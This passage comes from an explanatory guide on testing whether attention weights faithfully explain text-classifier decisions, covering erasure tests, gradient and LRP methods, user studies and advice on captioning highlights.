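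Someone choosing a type of classifier, or claiming that its attention is generally trustworthy, needs the tests that involve retraining. Wiegreffe and Pinter recommend choosing tasks that need attention, measuring the variation between random seeds, training adversaries and trying the weights in a simpler model. These tests are less useful for explaining last week's blocked message, because most of them involve models other than the one that blocked it.

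If a token passes the fourth step, the classifier needed that token's vector even with all the other vectors available. To find out whether the classifier needed the word itself, the owner has to remove the word from the message and run the encoder again.

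## Testing by removing tokens, and comparing attention with other methods

Suppose the owner of the spam filter deletes "free prize" from "Claim your free prize now 7731" and runs the filter again. If the filter still blocks the message, but accepts it once "7731" is deleted, the owner knows the decision depended on "7731". Researchers call this an erasure test. They use it to explain single decisions and to compare methods for ranking tokens, because a good ranking should put the tokens the classifier's decision depends on at the top.

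### Removing tokens until the decision changes

A common form of the test has four steps:

1. Rank the tokens by the score we want to test, such as attention weight.
2. Remove the highest-ranked token and classify the text again.
3. Continue down the ranking until the predicted label changes, and count the removed tokens.
4. Repeat this with other rankings, including a random one, and compare the counts.

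Ideally we would compare each count with the size of the smallest set of tokens whose removal changes the decision, but even a text of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets to try. Comparing it with the counts from other rankings takes far less computation. If removing tokens in another ranking's order changes the decision sooner, the count being tested is not the smallest possible.

The review "the plot was thin but acting superb throughout", with the peaked attention weights from earlier, shows how token rankings can differ. Suppose the evidence for "positive" is 4.0 in the vector for "acting", 3.0 for "superb", −0.5 for "but", −1.5 for "thin" and 0 for the rest. We remove a token by setting its weight to 0 and dividing the other weights by their sum. The table compares removing tokens in order of attention weight with removing them in order of weight times evidence.

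| Tokens removed | By attention weight | Probability of "positive" | By weight × evidence | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.80 | | 0.80 |
| 1 | superb | 0.51 | superb | 0.51 |
| 2 | thin | 0.72 | acting | 0.33 |
| 3 | plot | 0.78 | | |
| 4 | acting | 0.46 | | |

Attention needs four removals and the other ranking needs two. Removing "thin" makes the classifier more confident, because "thin" was evidence against the label.

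In general, if the total evidence is E, removing token i changes it by

αᵢ (E − eᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

where eᵢ is the evidence in that token's vector. Removing a token with a large weight therefore has little effect if its evidence is close to the weighted average E. If attention is flat, the change is (E − eᵢ) / (n − 1), so in a long text no single removal matters much and the order of the attention ranking is almost arbitrary.

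### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two other measures use the probability of the predicted label, so they can register an effect even when the label stays the same:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted tokens)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted tokens alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted tokens lowers the probability the classifier assigns to its prediction. It also has low sufficiency, because those tokens alone are enough to keep that probability high.

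| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| thin, superb (average threshold) | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| acting, superb | 0.47 | −0.16 |

The negative values mean that the classifier is more confident with the highlighted tokens alone than with the whole review.

The main objection to all these tests is that they use texts unlike any in the training data. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that the probability may drop because the altered text is strange rather than because an important word is missing. "The plot was thin but throughout" is barely grammatical, and training did not determine how the classifier should treat it. Replacing words with a mask token or a vector of zeros has the same problem.

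Removing the same number of tokens at random is a useful control because it also produces incomplete texts. The control is imperfect, since a sentence without "superb" may differ more from the training data than a sentence without "the". Retraining the classifier on incomplete texts would make them less unusual for it, but we would then be testing a different classifier.

The tests can also underestimate a token's importance. Mihaila notes that a model can compensate for a missing feature through other pathways. If a review contains two words of praise, removing only one might not change the classifier's output. Removing words in groups reduces this problem.

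### Removing the most attended parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied erasure tests to attention in 24 trained classifiers. They removed vectors at the attention layer, as in the example above, and left the encoder's computation unchanged. This is an easy test for attention, because the weights only have to rank the vectors that reach the attention layer, not the original words. They rescaled the remaining weights because the average vector would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happened in training.

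The models used six designs and were trained on four datasets. Three designs were hierarchical, with attention over words and then over sentences, and the other three had a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so they removed sentences from the hierarchical models and words from the others. Each design had a recurrent encoder that reads the full sequence, a convolutional encoder that combines each word with the two words on each side, or no encoder.

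They first removed only the item with the highest weight and, separately, another item chosen at random. The table gives the results for hierarchical models with recurrent encoders.

| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Texts where neither removal changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 89.6% |
| IMDB (film ratings) | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 84.2% |
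| Amazon (product ratings) | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 87.1% |
| Yelp (business ratings) | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 87.7% |

On Yahoo Answers, removing the top sentence changed the decision in 8.7 percent of texts where removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3 percent, and both removals changed the decision in 0.5 percent. The top sentence matters more often than a random one, but in about nine texts out of ten the classifier gave the same answer without it. On the other three datasets, removing it changed at most 16 percent of decisions. Serrano and Smith suggest that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. They still found the result surprising for models that usually choose among ten sentences or fewer.

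The changes in the output probabilities followed a similar pattern. Removing the top item nearly always had a larger effect than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two items had nearly equal attention weights. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

Serrano and Smith then removed items until the decision changed, using four rankings:

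- attention weight
- random order
- the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

In a two-class model with one attention layer, the gradient ranks tokens by the evidence in their vectors, and the product of the gradient and the attention weight ranks them by that evidence times the weight.

Removing tokens in order of attention usually changed the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but often much later than using the gradient rankings. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of those models, it needed fewer on more than half the texts. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention usually took slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone.

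The gradient's advantage came from removing sets of items. When only the top-ranked item was removed, the gradient's ranking changed fewer decisions than attention's in 14 of the 24 models. The product's top item changed more decisions than attention's in every model, so the product is the better choice when only one token can be highlighted.

For some models and rankings, the decision typically changed only after nearly every item was removed. This was most striking in the models with recurrent encoders and one attention layer, whose inputs were often longer than a hundred words. An explanation that consists of most of the text is of little use, even if the ranking is the best possible.

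### How the encoder changes the result

Decisions changed much sooner with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, at least in the models with one attention layer. They changed sooner still without an encoder. In those models, attention was at least about as good as the gradient ranking, but the product was often still the best of the four.

Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words across many vectors. In the formula for removing a token, eᵢ is always close to E if every vector contains nearly the same evidence, so the result hardly changes until the last vector is gone. In *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, Amini and Kosseim (2022) found evidence consistent with this using a different kind of test. They trained adversarial models and gave attention on film reviews a faithfulness score of 0.08 with a recurrent encoder and 0.38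 with one that processes each word separately.

Removing a token's vector can therefore give a different result from removing the word itself. In "the food was not good", removing the vector for "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.85 to 0.67, so the label stays the same. But the encoder has already used "not" to compute the vector for "good". If we delete "not" and run the encoder again, its input is "the food was good", and the classifier may well label the review positive.

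Removing a word from the input gives the same result as removing its vector from the attention layer only if the encoder processes each word separately, because deleting a word then leaves the other vectors unchanged. With any other encoder, the choice of test depends on the claim. Removing vectors tests whether the attention weights reflect what the attention layer used, but readers usually take a highlight to mean that the word itself mattered to the prediction, which is tested by removing words.

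### The case for input-attribution methods

Bastings and Filippova question why anyone would use attention to find the input words most relevant to a prediction. They argue that this is the goal in most of the debate, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Other attribution methods have this purpose and cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from different words.

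The table lists four such methods. Here xᵢ is the input vector of word i, f is the output for the chosen class, and gᵢ is the gradient of f with respect to xᵢ.

| Method | Score of word i | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | length of gᵢ | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient × input | gᵢ · xᵢ | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | (average of gᵢ over m steps from a baseline b to x) · (xᵢ − bᵢ) | m forward and backward passes |
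| Leave-one-out | f(text) − f(text without word i) | n + 1 forward passes |

The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the input. The other three methods are meant to measure how much the word contributed. If f = 5x and x is 0, the gradient is 5 but the input contributes nothing, and gradient × input correctly gives 0. A very confident classifier can have gradients near zero even for decisive words, so Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from an empty input, such as vectors of zeros, to the real one.

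Bastings and Filippova also discuss layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn, from the last layer back to the words.

They reject the usual practical arguments for attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and a backward pass is very fast. They find it odd that researchers such as Jain and Wallace judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients that much could use them directly. They also cite a study in which gradient-based methods aligned words better than attention did in translation, the field where researchers first displayed attention weights.

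Their conclusion applies only to this goal and this user. They accept that attention is worth studying as part of how a model works, and that it may help other users. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster when shown attention trained on human annotations than when shown untrained or random attention. They also concede that input-attribution methods can be unreliable, and that one number per word cannot fully explain a deep network.

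A later paper, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, argues that an explanation of a transformer should use the mechanisms central to its design, and that erasure scores may miss what attention reveals about internal processing. That is a reason to study attention, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which words were necessary for a decision. The paper's best explanations also combine attention with gradients, so they don't support using attention weights alone.

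### What the attention weights leave out

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* compares attention, gradients and LIME in a model simple enough for exact formulas. The model has one attention layer with several heads and no encoder below it. Each head averages the tokens' value vectors using the attention weights in its CLS row, then converts the average into a number. The output f is the mean of these numbers, and the model classifies the text as positive if f is above 0.

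For a model with one head, we can write the results in terms of each token's raw attention score zₜ, its softmax weight αₜ and the evidence eₜ in its value vector:

attention: αₜ

gradient × input: αₜ [eₜ + (eₜ − f) zₜ]

LIME: approximately 1.5 (αₜeₜ − α′ₜe′ₜ)

In the formula for LIME, α′ₜ and e′ₜ are the weight and evidence that the "unknown word" marker would have at the same position. LIME replaces words with this marker, so its score compares each word with the marker. Gradient × input has a second term because changing a word's vector also changes its attention weight. With several heads, we average the gradient and LIME scores over the heads.

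Both of the other methods include αₜ, which explains why they sometimes agree with attention. They also include the evidence eₜ, which does not appear in the attention formula. Reversing the sign of the output layer would make every positive prediction negative without changing any attention weight.

Attention weights therefore can't show that a token counted against the predicted class. For example, the average threshold highlights "thin" and "superb" in the same colour in the film review. If the marker contains no evidence, the LIME formula gives 2.03 for "superb", 0.54 for "acting" and −0.45 for "thin". The approximation is meant for long texts, so these values only illustrate the signs. In the paper's own example, every method gives "questionable" a large score, but only LIME and gradient × input show that it made the review less positive. Gradient length has the same limitation as attention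 because neither can be negative.

The analysis shows that attention weights omit part of the computation even in the simplest case. It does not cover the deeper layers and other steps of a real transformer, but adding layers is unlikely to make the weights more complete.

### Adding gradients to attention

The obvious remedy is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient, as Serrano and Smith did. In a two-class model with one attention layer, the product is each token's exact contribution to the total evidence. It can also help when attention is flat. With the nearly equal weights from the earlier example and the evidence assumed above, weight times evidence is 0.49 for "acting", 0.37 for "superb" and −0.19 for "thin", while the weights alone did not single out any of these words. But if the encoder gives every vector the same evidence, the products are as flat as the weights.

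Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, change the classifier as well. They want each vector's contribution to depend more on the word itself and less on its context. During training, the model learns a factor sᵢ for each word in its vocabulary, which is the same wherever the word appears. The weighted average becomes

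c = α₁s₁h₁ + … + αₙsₙhₙ

In the simplest version, the model learns one number per word, multiplies the word's input vector by that number and adds up the entries of the result to get sᵢ. Because sᵢ can be negative, the attention weight alone explains the prediction even less completely than before.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested five encoders, two kinds of attention and five datasets. They removed words from the text and reran the whole model. The table gives the average percentage of words they had to remove before the model's decision changed. The Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out columns are averages of the results they report for each dataset and kind of attention.

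| Encoder | Attention | Gradient × attention | Integrated Gradients | Leave-one-out | Gradient × attention, with word factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59 | 52 | 55 | 44 | 29 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 56 | 44 | 33 | 42 | 20 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 57 | 43 | 31 | 41 | 16 |
| Convolutional | 45 | 27 | 26 | 43 | 16 |
| Each word separately | 41 | 17 | 22 | 36 | 15 |

The first four columns compare explanations of the same ordinary models. With all five encoders, ranking words by plain attention required the most removals. Multiplying attention by the gradient helped most with the encoder that mixed the words least. With BERT, leaving out one word at a time gave the best ranking.

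The word factors lowered the numbers much further, and classification stayed about as accurate. On hospital records of patients with anaemia, the average number of words to remove fell from 220 to 44. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that their method beat leave-one-out, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in 40 of 50 comparisons. But those three methods explained models without the word factors, so the comparisons don't separate the effect of a better ranking from that of a model whose decisions may be easier to change. The three methods also improved in most cases when applied to the models with word factors.

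The word factors did not improve attention weights as a score on their own. With additive attention, removing the single word with the largest weight changed 8.4 percent of decisions in ordinary models and 7.3 percent in models with the simplest word factors. When the word was chosen by gradient × attention instead, adding these factors raised the figure from 11.7 to 14.0 percent.

### Attention inside Shapley values

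The 2025 paper on integrating attention into explanation frameworks presents a different combination for BERT, using Shapley values. These come from game theory and divide a result among players according to what each adds, on average, to every possible group of the others. SHAP applies this idea to a classifier by hiding groups of tokens and running the model many times. The new method replaces those runs with a simpler game that needs only one forward and one backward pass.

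In the most successful version, the value of a group is the sum of its tokens' scores, where the score of token i is

the average over all layers and heads of α(CLS, i) × max(0, gradient of the output with respect to α(CLS, i))

A token adds the same amount to every group it joins, so its Shapley value is proportional to its own score. This version is gradient × attention for the CLS rows. It discards negative gradients, so it can't show evidence against the class.

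The table gives comprehensiveness for BERT classifiers on short film-review excerpts (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News). The paper replaces the top 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens with a mask token, and the highest possible score under its formula is 0.6.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from CLS, averaged over heads and layers | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
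| Gradient × attention, all positions (Grad-SAM) | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Gradient × attention, CLS rows only | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone is clearly better than random, and adding gradients improves it greatly. The CLS version is about level with SHAP on the short excerpts, better on full reviews and worse on news. SHAP did at least slightly better on sufficiency in all three datasets, with the clearest difference on full reviews (0.179 against 0.208, where lower is better). The CLS version is a strong candidate for explaining many of a BERT classifier's decisions quickly.

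### Learning how to combine attention weights

ExpNet, which Mihaila published in January 2026, uses a network with only 16 hidden units to learn how to combine the attention weights to and from the CLS token. Mihaila trained it on marked examples from two tasks and tested it on a third.

| Task | ExpNet, F1 | Best of 13 other methods, F1 | Random marking, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.258 |
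| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.293 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.387 |

These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. ExpNet also had an advantage over the standard methods because it could mark any number of tokens. Some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on hate speech and grammatical errors when the measure depended only on the ranking of tokens.

ExpNet receives no information about the output layer, so, like plain attention, it would produce the same highlights if we reversed every prediction. It is useful for producing highlights that look right to people, but it needs an erasure test before anyone presents its highlights as reasons for a decision.

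### When the other methods disagree

Replacing attention with another method doesn't settle which words mattered, because the other methods also give conflicting results. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them on BERT by measuring each method's correlation with leave-one-out scores. It also removes tokens from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and calculates the gap between the two results. A larger gap means the method better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

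| Method | Correlation, SST | Removal gap, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

AttnLRP and CP-LRP are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed, while AttnLRP also passes relevance back through them. On the short SST texts, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP has the larger removal gap, so which method does better depends on the test.

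Leave-one-out has a smaller gap than both versions of LRP. This can happen because it removes one word at a time, so it can miss the importance of words that provide redundant evidence. Integrated Gradients did worse than attention rollout on both datasets, and on full reviews its ranking scored worse than the same ranking reversed. Integrated Gradients had done well with recurrent encoders in the tests by Chrysostomou and Aletras, so a method's results with one type of model don't reliably predict its results with another.

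You et al. also show that AttnLRP can give different explanations of the same function. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and the method splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. The inputs get 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the result zero.

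They also warn that if the raw attention scores are large but similar, the weights look flat even though removing a single input could have a strong effect. A flat distribution is therefore not evidence that no word mattered.

### When the test misleads

An erasure test can also favour a method simply because it gives every token a high score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a soft version of the sufficiency test, which keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. This avoids a hard cut-off, but higher scores keep more of the text.

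On film reviews with a Llama model, the methods kept between 8 and 80 words on average. Random scores kept 80 words and got a sufficiency score of 0.132, where higher is better in this version. Attention kept 17 words and scored 0.052, and Integrated Gradients kept 18 and scored 0.089, so random scores looked much more faithful than either by this test.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They then vary that share from 5 to 95 percent. With this correction, random scores came last of nine methods on the film reviews with both Llama and a second model, Mistral. Attention came first with one model and second with the other.

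Across five datasets, no method was consistently best at sufficiency. On the corrected version of comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average for both models. Plain attention did about as well as random scores, at 0.768 against 0.779 for one model and 0.507 against 0.499 for the other. In the sufficiency curves that Huang and Chan examine most closely, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. The models may need context, or the methods may put the top words in the wrong order, but the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

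These models generate text, so the figures may not apply to a BERT classifier. The correction applies to classifiers too, because any comparison of highlights should remove or keep the same number of tokens for every method.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the model, the number of decisions and the claim that the highlight has to support.

| Purpose | Method to try first | Main limitation |
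|---|---|---|
| Check whether a phrase decided one message | Delete or replace the phrase and run the classifier again | The altered text may be unnatural |
| Explain many decisions of a classifier with one attention layer | Attention weight × evidence | Ranks vectors, which may contain other words |
| Explain many decisions of a BERT classifier | Gradient × attention for the CLS rows | Hides evidence against the class |
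| Explain one disputed decision of a BERT classifier | Leave-one-out, then SHAP or removal of word groups | Slow on long texts |
| Show evidence for and against a label | LIME, SHAP or gradient × input | Results can differ between methods |
| Produce highlights that resemble human marks | ExpNet or another method trained on such marks | May not reflect the decision |
| Study how a model moves information between tokens | The attention weights themselves | Does not show which words decided the label |

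Before adopting one of these methods, a developer can compare two or three of them on a few hundred texts from the actual application. The comparison should include a random ranking, and the same number of words should be removed for each ranking. If removing the words a method ranks highest changes no more decisions than removing words at random, the developer should not present its highlights as reasons, even if they look sensible.

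## Showing the highlights to people

A developer can run erasure tests, but the person who reads the result usually sees only a text with some coloured words. Researchers judge these displays by comparing the highlights with words that people marked, timing people who use the highlights for a task, or measuring how much people trust the classifier. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls the practical benefit to users "utility" and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

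None of these measures can establish faithfulness, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave.

### Agreement with words that people marked

*An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* (Stevens and Su, 2020) reports some of the best results for attention. In many datasets, one person chooses the label and another later marks the words that seem to support it, so the marks may not show the first person's reasons. Stevens and Su avoided this by using professional editors' corrections to scientific papers. They used 1,321 corrections of spelling errors, such as "descripted", and 6,741 edits in which the editor only deleted text.

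They trained BERT to predict whether a sentence needed editing, then ranked each sentence's words by last-layer CLS attention and by gradient × input. Each ranking's score is 1 divided by the average rank of the words the editor had changed, adjusted so that a perfect ranking always scores 1.

| Ranking method | Spelling errors | Deleted text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.841 | 0.561 |
| Gradient × input | 0.407 | 0.189 |
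| Gradient × input, ignoring the sign | 0.701 | 0.306 |

Attention also came first with RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text. Attention's lead on spelling errors may come partly from adding up the attention to each word's pieces, which favours misspelt words. This is less likely to explain the lead on deleted text, because the editors often deleted ordinary words.

The sentences that BERT misclassified show that attention can agree with people about which words matter without faithfully explaining the model's decision. The misspelt word had the most attention for 60 percent of the spelling errors in sentences that BERT wrongly judged to need no editing. Presenting that highlight as the reason for the label would imply that BERT accepted the sentence because of the misspelling. The highlight could still help a reader notice the error and overrule BERT.

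Human highlights also vary. For *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators highlighted the words that supported a given explanation in 201 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Agreement was measured as the overlap between two highlights divided by everything that either covered. It was 0.889 between the two annotators, but only 0.659 and 0.712 when each was compared with the dataset's original highlights. A method that scores well below 1 on this dataset may therefore agree with the original highlights about as well as another person would.

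Attention can also be compared with eye movements, which doesn't require anyone to mark words. Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, used recordings of 12 people reading one set of sentences and 7 reading another. Of the four words readers looked at most, about 50 percent were also among the four with the most attention in the first set, and about 40 percent in the second. Two random choices of four words from a 19-word sentence would overlap by about 21 percent on average.

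This result comes from a classifier without a contextual encoder, so it may not hold for BERT. People also tend to look longer at long or unfamiliar words, whether or not those words matter to the sentiment. The first group rated the film in only 47 of 400 sentences, so most of their reading involved no judgement.

### Doing a task with the highlights

Bhan and colleagues tested whether highlights help people classify texts. Employees of a data science consulting firm each labelled 100 film texts, either as positive or negative reviews or as one of two genres. They did not see the classifier's label. The words had blue shading based on CLS attention, LIME, SHAP or random numbers. The table gives the average time per text and the share of correct answers.

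| Task | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 11.21 s, 95.2% |
| First genre task | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 8.79 s, 79.9% |
| Second genre task | 10.85 s, 85.9% | 11.25 s, 84.9% | 11.66 s, 80.0% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

People were 6 percent faster with attention highlights than with random ones on the sentiment task and 12 percent faster on the second genre task, both statistically significant differences. They were slightly slower on the first genre task, but the difference was not significant. The number of participants is unclear because the paper gives 50, 25 and 25 for the three tasks in one place and 100, 50 and 50 in another.

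The study had no plain-text condition, so we can't tell whether attention highlights helped people or random ones hindered them. The second is plausible, since in work by Ramírez and colleagues, cited in *HoT* (2025), good highlights reduced the time and effort of classifying texts, while poor ones made people less accurate. Bhan and colleagues also used only texts the classifier had labelled correctly, so their results don't show whether highlights help people catch its mistakes.

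*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) did include plain text. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with help from a transformer called XLNet. The display showed the predicted label and its probability, and highlighted the abstract using last-layer attention averaged over heads. The experts rated the highlights' helpfulness between 1.57 and 2.58 out of 5 on average, depending on the type of article and display. They rated the predicted probability above 4. XLNet's predictions were a good guide on this task, with an average F1 of 0.97.

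These ratings don't contradict the faster responses in the earlier study, because people can work faster with an aid they don't rate highly. The tasks also differed. A word like "superb" can be almost enough to identify a review's sentiment, whereas an expert may recognise the type of study from how the abstract describes its methods.

Carvallo and colleagues also compared ways of displaying the weights. The experts generally preferred background colour or text brightness to bars under the words, although people can compare bar lengths more precisely. Background colour had the lowest score for mental demand, at 37, compared with 46 for plain text and 49 each for brightness and bars. Plain text caused the least frustration. The study had five participants and their scores varied widely, so this is only weak evidence for choosing background colour.

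### Trust and reliance

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, reached a much more negative conclusion, but their study involved neither text nor attention weights. They showed 180 people the predictions of a network that identifies birds in photographs. Their "attention" explanations were heat maps from five methods, including LIME and LRP. They chose images because earlier work had found that such maps matched feature importance for images, and they wanted to know whether maps that did so would help people.

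After a familiarisation phase, participants judged which images the network would classify correctly. Justified positive trust was the share of the network's correct predictions that participants expected to be correct, and justified negative trust was the share of its errors that they expected. People who had seen heat maps did not do significantly better than people who had seen no explanations. Explanations that named concepts such as stripes did help, as did explanations that showed what change to the image would have led to a different answer. The paper reports these comparisons but not the groups' trust scores.

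The study therefore provides little evidence about attention weights in text classifiers, but its test would work well for them. A developer could show attention highlights to one group of readers, random highlights to a second and plain text to a third, then ask all of them to predict which new texts the classifier will get wrong. This is more informative than asking people to rate the display, as the customer-chat study did.

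People may also prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare written explanations with LRP word highlights for a system that detects fake product reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), the averages were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort. The written explanations were also rated better on the other three measures. Most of the ratings were so closely correlated that they probably reflect one general preference.

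Naveed and colleagues designed the written explanations to be plausible. They had interviewed ten people about what makes a review look fake, such as repeated urging to buy. They prompted a language model to classify the review and give reasons of this kind, and in a second prompt they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". They did not test whether these reasons were faithful. They limit their conclusion to this task, because fake and genuine reviews often use the same words.

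Several participants found the word highlights arbitrary. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Attention weights alone don't contain the information needed for such a note. If a language model writes one from the highlighted words, it can give a sensible reason that had no part in the classifier's decision.

Showing readers the whole text, and not just the highlighted words, may be a safer way to help them. In a fact-checking study that Sun describes, people generally treated the evidence as more reliable than the explanations of the system's verdict, though the study did not test token highlights.

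### When retraining changes the highlights

Readers normally see highlights from one trained model. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. Every run used the same 8,000 articles and differed only in the random seed, which determined the output layer's starting values, the order of the articles and which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training.

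The 100 most accurate models classified between 95.4 and 96.6 percent of the test articles correctly, and these differences were not statistically significant. Bogaert and colleagues compared the models' explanations of two short news texts that all the models had classified correctly. The correlation between models' explanations was only 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations. The researchers call the displays attention maps, but the scores come from LRP, so raw attention might vary more than these scores do, or less. Wiegreffe and Pinter had also found that attention weights can change with the seed, especially on one medical task.

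For a text about a parliamentary motion, two of the models mainly highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third highlighted political nouns such as "gouvernement" (government) and "partis" (parties). Readers who saw only one model's highlights might conclude that news is identified by its political vocabulary or by its style, depending on which model they saw. They wouldn't know that an equally accurate model gave the same answer with quite different highlights.

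The maps could still be faithful despite this variation, since each could correctly describe a different model. Bogaert and colleagues leave open whether the models really differ that much or the explanation method adds some of the variation. Either way, a single map is evidence about one trained model at most, not about how news differs from opinion in general.

The display should therefore identify which version of the model made the decision. To make a claim about the task, the developer should train several models and report how often each word passes the threshold, for example "superb: 10 of 10 models; thin: 6 of 10". Each training run in this study took about eight minutes on one graphics processor, so ten would take about 80 minutes.

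### Writing the caption

The caption should claim only what the developer has evidence for. Readers can easily take "the model attended to this word" to mean "the model decided because of this word", which is a different claim. "This word had a high attention weight" is less likely to suggest a human reader concentrating on the word.

| Claim in the caption | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Superb" had a high attention weight | The weight and the average for the text |
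| The decision depended on "superb" | Deleting the word and running the classifier again changes the label |
| "Superb" counted towards "positive" | A method that separates evidence for and against the label |
| Classifiers trained this way usually highlight "superb" | The same result from several random seeds |

Suppose a display highlights "thin" and "superb" in the review "the plot was thin but acting superb throughout", using the peaked weights from the earlier example. This caption would be misleading:

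> The model classified this review as positive because of the highlighted words.

It presents "thin" as a reason for the positive label, although in that example "thin" counted against it. It also leaves out the threshold and the weights. A better caption would be:

> The classifier labeled this review positive, with probability 0.80. The highlighted words, "superb" (0.45) and "thin" (0.20), have attention weights above this review's average of 0.125. Weights in this review range from 0.03 to 0.45. The weights do not show whether a word counted for or against the label, or whether the label would change without it.

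A separate note can give the model version, the layer and the rule for combining heads. It should also name the method, because Akula and Zhu, like Bogaert and colleagues, use the word "attention" for scores that are not attention weights.

The colours can mislead too. Green and red suggest evidence for and against a label, so a single neutral colour is better for attention. The same shade should mean the same multiple of the average weight in every text, and a legend should show the scale.

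A text that fails the flatness check should carry the note suggested earlier instead of highlights, followed by the range of its weights. Any report or demonstration should include these texts and a count of them. If the developer leaves them out, readers will see only the sharpest maps and overestimate how often attention concentrates on particular words.
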